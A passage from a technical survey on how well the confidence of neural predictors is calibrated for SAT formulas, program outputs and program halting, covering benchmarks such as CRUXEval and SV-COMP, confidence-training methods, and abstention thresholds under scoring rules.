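| 0.95 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.52 |

A network like NeuroSAT that finds no solution and keeps voting weakly for "unsatisfiable" would be near the second row. One that votes strongly because a familiar pattern is present or absent would be in the third row. The published accuracies don't distinguish these cases.

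A network's probabilities can still be useful when its accuracy is 50%. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to every satisfiable formula and 0.1 to every unsatisfiable one, it classifies them all as unsatisfiable and is right half the time on a balanced test set, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. Someone with a few solved formulas from the family could correct its outputs.

The closest measurements come from networks that label the nodes of other kinds of graph. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that in one test with shifted features, a standard network had 47% accuracy and an ECE of 0.35. Correcting its confidence after training reduced the ECE to 0.26, while a training method designed to estimate uncertainty reduced it to 0.14.

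In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derives how far a simplified network's confidence is off after a shift. If the network was calibrated before the shift and gives its answer log-odds of t, the true log-odds afterward are κt. The factor κ depends on how informative the features are and how often edges join nodes of the same class. When κ is below 1, the network is overconfident. At κ = 0.2, answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 64% of the time. Temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one number, can correct this, but a temperature fitted before the shift is wrong afterward. On five real graphs, a single temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration, but Bahi's method for estimating it without labels was unreliable.

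A shift can also make a network underconfident. Cameron and colleagues found that the exchangeable network's internal representations of formulas became less spread out as the formulas grew. If its scores for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas follow two normal curves whose centers stay fixed while both narrow, the variance would have to fall by about half for accuracy to rise from 73% at 100 variables to 81% at 600. That makes κ about 2.1, so an answer with a stated confidence of 70% would be right 86% of the time. This estimate depends on the assumed curves, and Cameron and colleagues did not compare the network's probabilities with its accuracy.

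A single κ is probably too simple for NeuroSAT. On formulas with 200 variables, a "satisfiable" answer backed by a working assignment is still certain, while an "unsatisfiable" answer after 26 rounds is little better than a guess. One temperature would lower the confidence in both answers, although only the confidence in "unsatisfiable" should be lowered.

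## Language-model confidence in predicted program outputs

A language model can predict a program's entire output from its source code, whereas a SAT classifier predicts only a single yes or no. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of these output predictions, but rarely the calibration of the model's confidence in them. Most of the evidence on confidence comes from a related task, in which models judge programs they wrote themselves.

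### Predicting what a function returns

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, contains 800 short Python functions, each with an input. The model has to give the exact output. Here is a function of similar size:

```python
def f(xs):
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            xs.remove(x)
    return xs
```

For the input [2, 4, 6, 5], the function returns [4, 5], though a reader might expect [5] because the code seems to remove the even numbers. Python goes through the list by position. When the function removes the 2, the 4 moves into the first position, but the loop continues with the second position and skips it.

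Running a CRUXEval function takes a fraction of a second and gives the right output, so the benchmark tests whether models can follow code, not whether prediction saves time. Prediction is useful when running the code is slow, unsafe or impossible. A simulation might take days, a suspicious script might delete files, and a function copied from a larger system might need a database that isn't available.

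### High scores that small changes can lower

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on the functions in CRUXEval, using both the original inputs and ten slightly changed versions of each. The table gives accuracy on 684 functions for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best of the smaller open models.

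| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

The best models now score about the same on the original benchmark but differ on the new inputs. Renaming the variables or rewriting the code without changing its behavior also lowered GPT-5.2's score to about 76%. Adding instructions about types and errors to the prompt lowered it to 76% even on the original functions and inputs. Memorizing the published questions and answers would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

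GPT-5.2's errors cluster in particular functions. The model predicted all ten outputs correctly for 56% of functions, whereas at its accuracy of 79.6%, randomly spread errors would have left only about 10% of functions without an error. Ten inputs to one function therefore provide much weaker evidence about calibration than one input to each of ten functions.

Some changed inputs made the functions stop with an error. With the original prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the right kind of error in only 15% of these cases, against 49% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72% for GPT-5 Nano. Adding an instruction to consider errors, with one example, raised these figures to 81%, 98% and 88%. When the functions ran normally, however, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81% with the original prompt to 76% with a prompt that had instructions about both errors and types, partly because it now predicted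 errors that didn't occur. The prompt can thus change which answers a model considers, and any confidence estimate obtained with the same prompt fails to account for the answers left out.

These results all measure accuracy, so inferring a calibration error from them requires an assumption about confidence. For example, if GPT-5.2 had 99% confidence in every answer, it would be calibrated on the original inputs and overconfident by about 20 percentage points on the new ones.

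### Four signals and their costs

The confidence signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability that the model already assigns to each token (a short piece of text) as it generates the answer. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, as with the regression language models that write numbers as text. Some researchers use the average instead, which can hide a doubtful token. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average is 0.92, but the product is 0.27. This matters for program outputs because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which studied revised code rather than predicted outputs, compared whole-sequence scores with finer-grained ones, such as the minimum token probability. The finer-grained scores did better,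 while the whole-sequence scores, after rescaling, tended to give nearly every answer the same confidence.

Reasoning makes token probability less useful. A model that works through the loop step by step has usually written down the result before it gives its final answer. The final tokens then have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was right. The model's overall probability for an answer averages over all the reasoning r that it might have written:

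P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) · P(answer | r)

The probabilities of the final tokens give only P(answer | r), where r is the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. Many companies also don't show users their models' token probabilities.

A second signal is the model's probability that its answer is true. The user shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token. If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest on other words, the normalized confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This takes one more pass through the model and also requires access to probabilities. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports that, in tests on generated code, letting the model reason before judging the answer raised this signal's AUROC from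 0.68 to 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but used a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to estimate confidence without access to token probabilities. The user randomly samples many answers to the same question, and the confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it. Twenty samples take about 20 times as much computation as one, but they average over different reasoning, which the token probabilities of a single answer can't do.

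With verbalized confidence, the model writes a number such as "0.9" after its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model, but the evidence on its quality is mixed. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B regularly stated too high a confidence after answering general questions, while a measure based on many samples stayed reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before its final answer greatly improved the stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that six reasoning models expressed their confidence more accurately than models that don't reason at length. Both findings can be true, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than those models and still be overconfident.

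### When 14 of 20 samples agree, and when all 20 do

Suppose a model predicts the output of the function above 20 times. Fourteen samples give [4, 5], five give [5] and one gives [4, 6, 5]. The confidence in [4, 5] is 14/20, or 0.70. Parsing each sample as a Python value before comparing them removes differences in spacing and quotation marks.

The 0.70 is a rough estimate, from 20 samples, of how often the model would give this answer. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, and a 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Halving the standard error would take 80 samples.

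Even an exact agreement rate might not be calibrated. If 70% of samples agree and the wrong samples are scattered over many answers, the most common answer may be right much more than 70% of the time, which would make the agreement rate underconfident.

Errors shared across samples have the opposite effect. *CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended CRUXEval to 19 programming languages and found that each language had its own difficulties. For example, Julia numbers list items from 1, while Python numbers them from 0. If a is [10, 20, 30], the Julia expression a[2] gives 20. A model that has seen a lot of Python and little Julia might apply Python's rule and predict 30. If it does so every time, all 20 samples agree on the wrong answer and the confidence is 1.

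More samples wouldn't help, because agreement measures how much the answers vary, and every sample repeats this error. Random forests can fail in the same way beyond the range of their training data, where all the trees give the same wrong forecast. The other three signals come from the same model and may fail too. The model would give the answer 30 a high token probability, and a model that applies Python's rule when it answers is likely to apply it again when it checks the answer or states its confidence.

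*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives evidence that models fall back on familiar rules. Models were given a program and formal rules for its language, then asked whether the program would run successfully or stop with an error. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules differed from the usual ones, for instance when keywords had swapped meanings. The study attributes this drop to patterns from the models' original training. It reports accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models were also overconfident.

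### What studies of generated code found in 2024

In the best-known early work on calibration for code, Spiess and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Codex on completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs. They counted an answer as right if the code passed its tests or, by a stricter standard, matched the known solution exactly.

The ECE of the models' confidence ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Among thousands of line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Codex was well calibrated on the narrower question of whether the next token matched the original code, which is close to its training objective. A very likely token can still be part of a bug, because the code the model learned from also contains bugs.

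Asking the models to judge their own code helped only in some settings. The clearest improvement came from giving GPT-3.5 solved examples similar to the current task, which raised its skill score on line completion from 0 to 0.15. Rescaling the confidence with a fitted logistic curve, known as Platt scaling, generally helped but required code with known results. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* later tested this method on more than 24 million interactions in code editors. A single curve for all users didn't consistently make the confidence more useful, but curves fitted to individual users could help with enough data. That study compared confidence with whether developers accepted a suggestion, not whether the code was correct.

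### Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence

Developers now train many reasoning models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding right answers. This reward takes no account of confidence, so a wrong answer costs the model the same whether it states 0.5 or 0.99. The method RLCR subtracts a penalty for miscalibration. With a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

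reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.09. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

For any true probability p, this is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p. The maximum, p², rises with p, so the model can't gain by giving worse answers that are easier to predict.

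In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared RLCR with other methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model wrote programs and stated its confidence in them, and tests checked whether the programs were correct. RLCR reduced the average ECE on four sets of coding problems from 0.418 to 0.075. Training with a reward for correctness alone reduced it to 0.182, though the result varied widely between runs. Part of that reduction came from accuracy rising from 46% to 58%, closer to the model's high confidence. RLCR raised accuracy slightly less, to 55%.

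Fan and colleagues argue that having a model write its confidence as text limits calibration. The model samples the number like any other word, so the same answer might get 0.9 on one attempt and 0.7 on the next. If these have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected Brier score is higher than if the model always reported the mean, 0.82. The difference is the variance, about 0.01. After RLCR training, the model also used only about a dozen different values on the coding problems, so many right and wrong answers had exactly the same confidence.

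Their alternative, CREDO, reads the confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H for high and L for low:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

CREDO's confidence, c, is a trained version of the true-or-false probability. If H has a probability of 0.3 and L 0.1, c is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Because c changes smoothly with the network's weights, training can reduce its squared error directly, while RLCR has to sample numbers and test which ones earn a high reward. On code, CREDO had an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0.064, only slightly better than RLCR's ECE. Its advantage in discrimination was larger, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.82.

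CREDO's training target has a small miscalibration built in. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the target for each attempt is halfway between its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight that were right. If six were right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Fan and colleagues prove that the ideal readout under this target lies between the attempt's chance of being right and the model's average on the problem. With their settings, an attempt with a 20% chance of being right, on a problem the model solves 75% of the time, would get a confidence of 0.44.

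### Why rare confidence values stay rare

Wang and colleagues found that RLCR lowered the ECE of verbalized confidence without raising the AUROC. They attribute this to the confidence values the model stated before RLCR training. Training by reward can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes writes, and in three open models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 0.5. The values clustered on a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers.

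The paper shows this with a formula. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes the confidence value c_i, u_i the expected reward for that value and J the average reward over all values. The training signal that raises or lowers the score of c_i is

π_i · (u_i − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state its confidence as either 0.9 or 0.3. The negative Brier loss averages −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3, so 0.3 is better. If the model states 0.3 half the time, the training signal favoring 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the signal is 0.0036, about 25 times weaker.

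After RLCR training, the model was still too confident on hard problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the benchmark MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To correct this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on answers with corrected confidence values, using equal numbers of examples for each value. This improved calibration and discrimination for five reward methods. Their 16 benchmarks cover mathematics and general reasoning but not code.

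The two papers disagree about whether RLCR improves discrimination. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.64 before training to 0.83 after. Both groups trained the same model on the same mathematics problems but evaluated it differently. Fan and colleagues also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, which may partly explain the disagreement.

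### From code to mathematics and back

Fan and colleagues trained each model on either mathematics or code, then tested it on the other subject without further changes. In the table, "same subject" means the model was tested on the subject it was trained on, and "other subject" means it was tested on the one it wasn't.

| Test | Training method | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subject | ECE, other subject |
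|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Correctness reward only | 58% | 0.182 | 50% | 0.315 |
| Code | RLCR | 55% | 0.075 | 50% | 0.228 |
| Code | CREDO | 60% | 0.064 | 50% | 0.138 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward only | 71% | 0.199 | 56% | 0.335 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 68% | 0.159 | 52% | 0.170 |
| Mathematics | CREDO | 75% | 0.103 | 56% | 0.117 |

Calibration worsened more where accuracy fell less. On mathematics, RLCR models trained on code were 17 percentage points less accurate than those trained on mathematics, but their ECE was almost the same. On code, the mathematics-trained models were only five points less accurate than the code-trained ones, but their ECE was three times as high.

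On code, RLCR models trained on mathematics discriminated almost as well as those trained on code, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.82 respectively. The mathematics-trained models could still rank their programs, but their stated confidence was poorly calibrated. Their average Brier score was 0.229, worse than the roughly 0.208 from assigning every program in a test set the model's average accuracy on that set. The models trained on code scored 0.146, compared with 0.213 for the same baseline.

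Calibration also varied widely across the test sets behind these averages. The RLCR models trained on code had an ECE of 0.03 on a general set of mathematics problems, where they were right 70% of the time, and 0.33 on problems from the 2026 AIME contest, where they were right 21% of the time. The RLCR models trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.27 on the same contest, so the difficulty of the problems, rather than the change of subject, accounts for much of the error. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME figures are uncertain.

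All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the coding tasks require it to write a program rather than predict its output. A shift from code to mathematics is also larger than most shifts between families of programs.

### New programming languages

CRUXEVAL-X isolates the effect of the programming language by translating the same functions into each language. A rule-based program translated the test cases, and language models translated the functions until the translations passed those tests. The evaluation uses 500 problems that exist in every language, so score differences between languages can't come from different problems.

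Of the 24 models in the 2024 study, the best reached about 70% accuracy. More surprisingly, small models trained only on Python predicted 16 to 26% of outputs correctly in other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python, so some of what they had learned carried over to languages they had hardly seen. These scores are far below those of 2026 models on the Python version. The study generated one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, and did not measure confidence. If a model trained on Python had kept a confidence of 25.6% in every language, it would have been overconfident by up to about 10 percentage points.

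Campos and colleagues measured confidence in generated programs, rather than predicted outputs, across languages and benchmarks. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each was correct. The researchers compared the discrimination, but not the calibration, of the probability of "Yes" and other signals, including a probe (a logistic regression on the network's internal activations).

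For Qwen3-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 in the language it was trained on and 0.79 in a new one. The probability of "Yes" scored 0.76 in both cases. For gpt-oss, the probe fell from 0.86 to 0.69, no better than the probability of "Yes". The stability of the probability of "Yes" is only weak evidence that it withstands a change of language. Its original and "shifted" scores would be nearly equal in any case, because it has no trained part except a temperature and both scores are averages over the same three languages.

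The published figures also allow a rough check of calibration. A model accepts a program when "Yes" is more likely than "No". If these probabilities were calibrated and added up to about 1, at least half of the accepted programs would pass their tests, and at most half of the rejected ones would. The table gives the actual shares, calculated from the pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracies for one of the study's three data splits. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The last three rows use the same contest problems in different languages.

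| Programs | Qwen3-Coder: all that pass | Accepted that pass | Rejected that pass | gpt-oss: all that pass | Accepted that pass | Rejected that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 55% | 76% | 26% | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 46% | 26% | 46% | 59% | 36% |
| Contest problems, Python | 42% | 68% | 21% | 77% | 88% | 70% |
| Contest problems, C++ | 24% | 39% | 17% | 68% | 77% | 64% |
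| Contest problems, Java | 38% | 59% | 28% | 60% | 79% | 48% |

When Qwen3-Coder accepted one of its own programs, the program passed 68% of the time in Python but only 39% of the time in C++, so the model was overconfident in C++. Gpt-oss was underconfident on Python contest problems, where 70% of the programs it rejected were correct. On BigCodeBench, its verdicts were consistent with calibration. A single correction for either model would therefore be wrong for some languages or benchmarks.

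Discrimination also differed between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and 0.65 on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench did about as well as that probability on BigCodeBench, with an AUROC of 0.66, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench did worse than it on LiveCodeBench, with 0.70.

Much of this discrimination comes from recognizing hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, in a new language, every signal had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. In familiar languages, a probe for Qwen3-Coder given only the problem, before the model had written any code, did as well as one also given the program. Such confidence can help someone decide which problems need checking, but it is a poor guide for choosing among solutions to the same problem.

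Agreement did poorly in the same tests. The study's measure, EigenScore, scored 0.50 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and 0.53 on the three languages, at or barely above chance. But EigenScore compares the network's internal states for different programs, not what the programs do. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, point out that a function that finds the largest number in a list can differ by one character from one that finds the smallest, and that standard measures of similarity treat the two as nearly identical. Their method runs the sampled programs on generated inputs and compares the results. It reached an AUROC above 0.85 on several benchmarks, but it requires running code. Predicted outputs can be compared directly, without running code.

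## Predicting whether a program halts, and when to answer "unknown"

A program has a final output only if it stops, and predicting whether it stops can be harder than predicting what it prints. A solver with enough time can determine whether any SAT formula is satisfiable, but no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A predictor therefore needs a rule for when to answer "unknown".

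### Why halting is a special case

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "does not halt". The decider would be wrong about that program. The proof rules out a method that correctly answers every case, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown" or one that gives calibrated probabilities.

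A run that stops proves that the program halts on that input. A run that is still going proves nothing, unless it returns to exactly the same state as before. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give an example in C, which looks like this in Python:

```python
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 1 and y at −1,000, the loop stops after 2,002 rounds, although an observer who sees x grow to 500,501 over the first 1,000 rounds might conclude that it never ends. Because y rises by 1 each round, it eventually becomes positive, and from then on x falls. This argument covers all starting values, which test runs cannot do.

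### Labels from a time limit

The easiest way to label training programs is to run each one and record "does not halt" if it reaches a time limit. This mislabels programs that halt after the limit, though every "halts" label is correct. If y starts at minus one billion, the loop above takes about two billion iterations, so in Python it would exceed a five-second limit even though it halts. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network by Alon and David (2022) that used timeouts as a stand-in for non-termination.

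These errors matter most when non-halting programs are rare. According to *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), real systems typically have hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each non-terminating one. Suppose a collection has 1,000 programs that halt and one that doesn't, and 1% of the halting ones exceed the limit. Eleven programs time out and are labeled "does not halt", ten of them wrongly. A model calibrated to these labels would give "does not halt" an average probability of 1.1%, which is 11 times too high. The error varies by program family, because slower programs produce more wrong labels.

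### Halting in small Python programs

*CWM* introduces a language model of the same name, which Meta trained partly on records of Python code being run. It also introduces a halting test that uses a time limit more carefully. The team took C programs with known answers from two public collections, used a language model to translate them into Python, and checked by hand that the answers still held. This gave 115 programs that halt and 115 that don't. A model that answered "does not halt" also had to give an input on which the program would run forever. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the known answer and the program was still running on that input after five seconds.

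The known answer prevents a slow program that halts from counting as non-halting. A model can still get credit for the wrong input if the program eventually halts on that input but runs forever on another. The scores can therefore be too high but never too low.

CWM and Qwen3-32B each scored 94% when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning they scored 37% and 49%, while always answering "halts" scores 50%. The team cautions that the programs are small and that half of them don't halt, unlike in real software. If a model misclassified 6% of halting programs and 6% of non-halting ones, and there were 1,000 halting programs for each non-halting one, it would label about 61 programs per 1,001 as non-halting, and only one of those labels would be right.

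### Five language models on competition programs

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software-verification tools, has a termination category, where a C program counts as terminating only if it halts on every possible input. One program in this category adds 1 to a negative number i until i reaches 0, but skips the addition when i is −5. It halts if i starts at −3 but runs forever if i starts at −7, so the right answer is "does not halt".

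Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 termination programs from the 2025 competition, of which 65.6% halt. They scored each model on a single answer and on a combined answer from ten samples. If all the samples that answered "halts" or "does not halt" agreed, their answer became the combined answer. Otherwise, the combined answer was "unknown". The table compares the models with the competition's top three tools. The highest possible score is 4,079.

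| System | Score, one sample | Score, ten samples | "Unknown", one sample | "Unknown", ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |
| PROTON | 3,685 | | | |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | | | |
| AProVE | 2,219 | | | |

With ten samples, GPT-5 and Claude would have placed second and third. Combining samples helped every model, and it helped the weaker ones most because it withheld many of their wrong answers.

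The ranking is less secure than the scores make it look. The competition gives equal weight to four groups of programs, and one group has only 34 programs. A single wrong "halts" in that group lowers the score by about 548 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON. The study's standard deviation of 47 points for GPT-5 reflects variation in the model's answers, not in the choice of programs.

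### Backing the answer with a proof

To earn points for "does not halt", an entrant also has to supply a witness, a graph of program steps that leads into an endless cycle. For the program above, the cycle is the loop at i = −5. Sultan and colleagues checked the witnesses with UAutomizer. The witness was valid for 41% of GPT-5's correct "does not halt" answers, 41% of Claude's, 31% of CWM's, 27% of GPT-4o's and 25% of Qwen3's. These shares may be slightly low, since the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

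Some failures were formatting errors, which affected about a quarter of CWM's witnesses but none of GPT-5's. On 40 short non-halting programs, Claude, CWM and Qwen3 correctly described the inputs that cause an endless run, such as "i ≤ −5", 82 to 87% of the time, and produced valid graphs 75 to 80% of the time. The low shares on the full set are therefore probably due largely to longer programs.

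SV-COMP has scored "halts" answers without requiring a checked proof, but it plans to make checking mandatory from 2027. Language models can already help produce these proofs. Li, Hu and colleagues built RAINFALL, in which a model proposes a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every round of a loop and can't fall forever. A separate program checks each proposal, and RAINFALL answers "unknown" if none passes within its budget. It proved that 333 of 358 halting programs halt, compared with 311 for the 2026 version of PROTON. Each "halts" answer comes with a checked proof, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

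### The threshold for answering

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists SV-COMP's scoring rules, which have been the same since 2021. A correct "halts" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not halt" with a confirmed witness earns 1 point and a wrong "does not halt" loses 16. "Unknown" earns 0.

If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for "halts" is

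2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

This is above zero only if p is greater than 32/34, or 94.1%. For "does not halt" with a valid witness, the expected score is 17p − 16, which gives the same threshold. In general, if a right answer earns g and a wrong one loses l, the expected score is above zero when p > l/(g + l). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same rule with g = 1.

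An entrant should therefore answer "halts" if the probability of halting is above 94.1%, "does not halt" if it is below 5.9%, and "unknown" in between. A model that predicted the base rate of 65.6% for every program would be calibrated but would always answer "unknown" and score zero. Answering "halts" every time would lose an average of 9.7 points per program, before the weighting by group.

The threshold for "does not halt" is higher if the witness might fail. A correct answer earns nothing without a confirmed witness, so if a share v of correct answers have a confirmed witness, the threshold becomes 16/(16 + v). For GPT-5, v is 41%, which gives a threshold of 97.5%. An entrant could avoid most of this risk, while losing few points, by checking the witness first and answering "unknown" if the check fails.

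### The cost of a few points of overconfidence

Suppose a model assigns 96% confidence to each answer in a set. The table gives the average score per answer at different levels of accuracy, assuming that every correct "does not halt" answer has a valid witness.

| Share actually right | "Halts" | "Does not halt" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | +1.66 | +0.83 |
| 96% | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| 91% | −1.06 | −0.53 |
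| 85% | −3.10 | −1.55 |

If the model is overconfident by five percentage points, 1,000 "halts" answers lose 1,060 points instead of earning 640. Underconfidence loses fewer points. A model that answers "unknown" when it would have been right 99% of the time gives up 1.66 points per answer, and it can never give up more than 2.

An ECE averaged over all confidence levels could easily miss an error of this size near the threshold. Detecting the error also takes many programs. With 100 answers that are right about 94% of the time, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 2.4 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 560 answers.

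### Whether models apply such a rule

The SV-COMP study warned models in the prompt that wrong answers lose points, with the largest loss for a wrong "halts", and recommended answering "unknown" when not confident. The prompt didn't include the point values, so a model couldn't have calculated the 94.1% threshold from it. GPT-5 and Claude almost never answered "unknown" in single samples. Requiring ten samples to agree withheld more answers, but agreement isn't a probability of being right, since all ten samples can share an error.

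Stating the threshold may not be enough to make a model abstain when it should. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on general-knowledge questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. Moon also cites a test in which four leading models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

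A program outside the model can instead apply the threshold to a recalibrated confidence. In Moon's tests, this did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the calibration and test questions came from the same source. It did worse than the line at a threshold of 75% when they came from different question sets. Moon tested small models on trivia, so the result is only indirect evidence about halting, but any external threshold depends on calibration in the same way.

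### Program types and familiar benchmarks

Neither the SV-COMP study nor *CWM* measured calibration. Sultan and colleagues take the small gap between GPT-5's one-sample and ten-sample scores as a sign of better calibration, but it mainly shows that the model's answers were consistent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting a score that rewards abstention, the abstention rate, and the Brier or log score of the model's stated confidence. Neither halting study could report a Brier or log score of this kind because neither asked for a stated probability.

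Neither study held out a type of program either, but Sultan and colleagues broke down GPT-5's errors by type. It failed on 1.3% of the largest type, product lines, and on 15% of a group of multithreaded programs, mostly by wrongly answering "does not halt". If all the failures in that group were wrong "does not halt" answers, GPT-5 would average at most 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 16 = −0.7 points per program, less than it would get by answering "unknown" every time. The programs it wrongly said would halt were also longer, averaging about 13,500 tokens, against 4,400 for those it correctly said would halt. A confidence that is accurate across the whole benchmark could therefore be too high for long or multithreaded programs.

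The models may also have seen the benchmark during training, because SV-COMP publishes its programs and expected answers. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely because accuracy falls on harder programs, GPT-4o does much worse than the reasoning models, and many correct answers come with invalid witnesses. The last point is weak evidence, since a model that had memorized only the answers would also produce invalid witnesses. *CWM* provides better evidence, since replacing the names in its Python programs with neutral ones didn't reduce accuracy. But those programs are much simpler than many in SV-COMP, and they also come from public collections.

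The dedicated tools had the same kind of advantage. Beyer and Strejček describe a training phase in which teams repeatedly submit their tools, see the results on the competition's programs and fix errors. Both the models and the tools may therefore have been developed using the programs on which they were scored.

Even partial memorization could affect the decision to answer. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 30% of its programs and is right on 93% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, just above the threshold, so it earns points by answering on every program. On a new family of equal difficulty, with no answers to recall, it would be right 93% of the time, and each "halts" answer would lose an average of 0.38 points.

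## Testing and repairing calibration on a new family

Users can often check a forecast about a computation by running the computation. Someone who plans to rely on a model for 10,000 formulas from a new source can draw 50 at random, solve them, and compare the results with the model's confidence. However, the hardest instances may not finish, and long runs are the most likely to exceed their predicted bounds.

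### What 50 solved instances can show

If a model's 90% bounds hold for 90% of a family's instances, the share that hold in a random sample of n instances has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). This is 4.2 percentage points for 50 instances and 2.1 for 200.

A sample of 50 runs can catch large errors but often misses smaller ones. Suppose the user rejects the bounds if ten or more of the 50 runs exceed them. Bounds with 90% true coverage fail this test only 2.5% of the time, and bounds with 60% true coverage almost always fail it. But bounds with 80% true coverage fail only 56% of the time.

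For a satisfiability classifier, 50 formulas are enough to roughly compare average confidence with overall accuracy, but not to estimate a full calibration curve. If each of ten bins holds five formulas and the true accuracy in a bin is 70%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 20 points.

### When hard instances time out

Suppose the user stops every run at 1,000 seconds, and the 50 runs turn out as follows.

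| Result | Runs | Did the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within its bound | 29 | Yes |
| Finished after its bound | 1 | No |
| Stopped at 1,000 seconds, with a lower bound than that | 8 | No |
| Stopped at 1,000 seconds, with a higher bound than that | 12 | Unknown |

Coverage is 29/30 (97%) among the finished runs, but between 29/50 (58%) and 41/50 (82%) among all 50. Evaluating only the finished runs would therefore have hidden how poor the bounds are.

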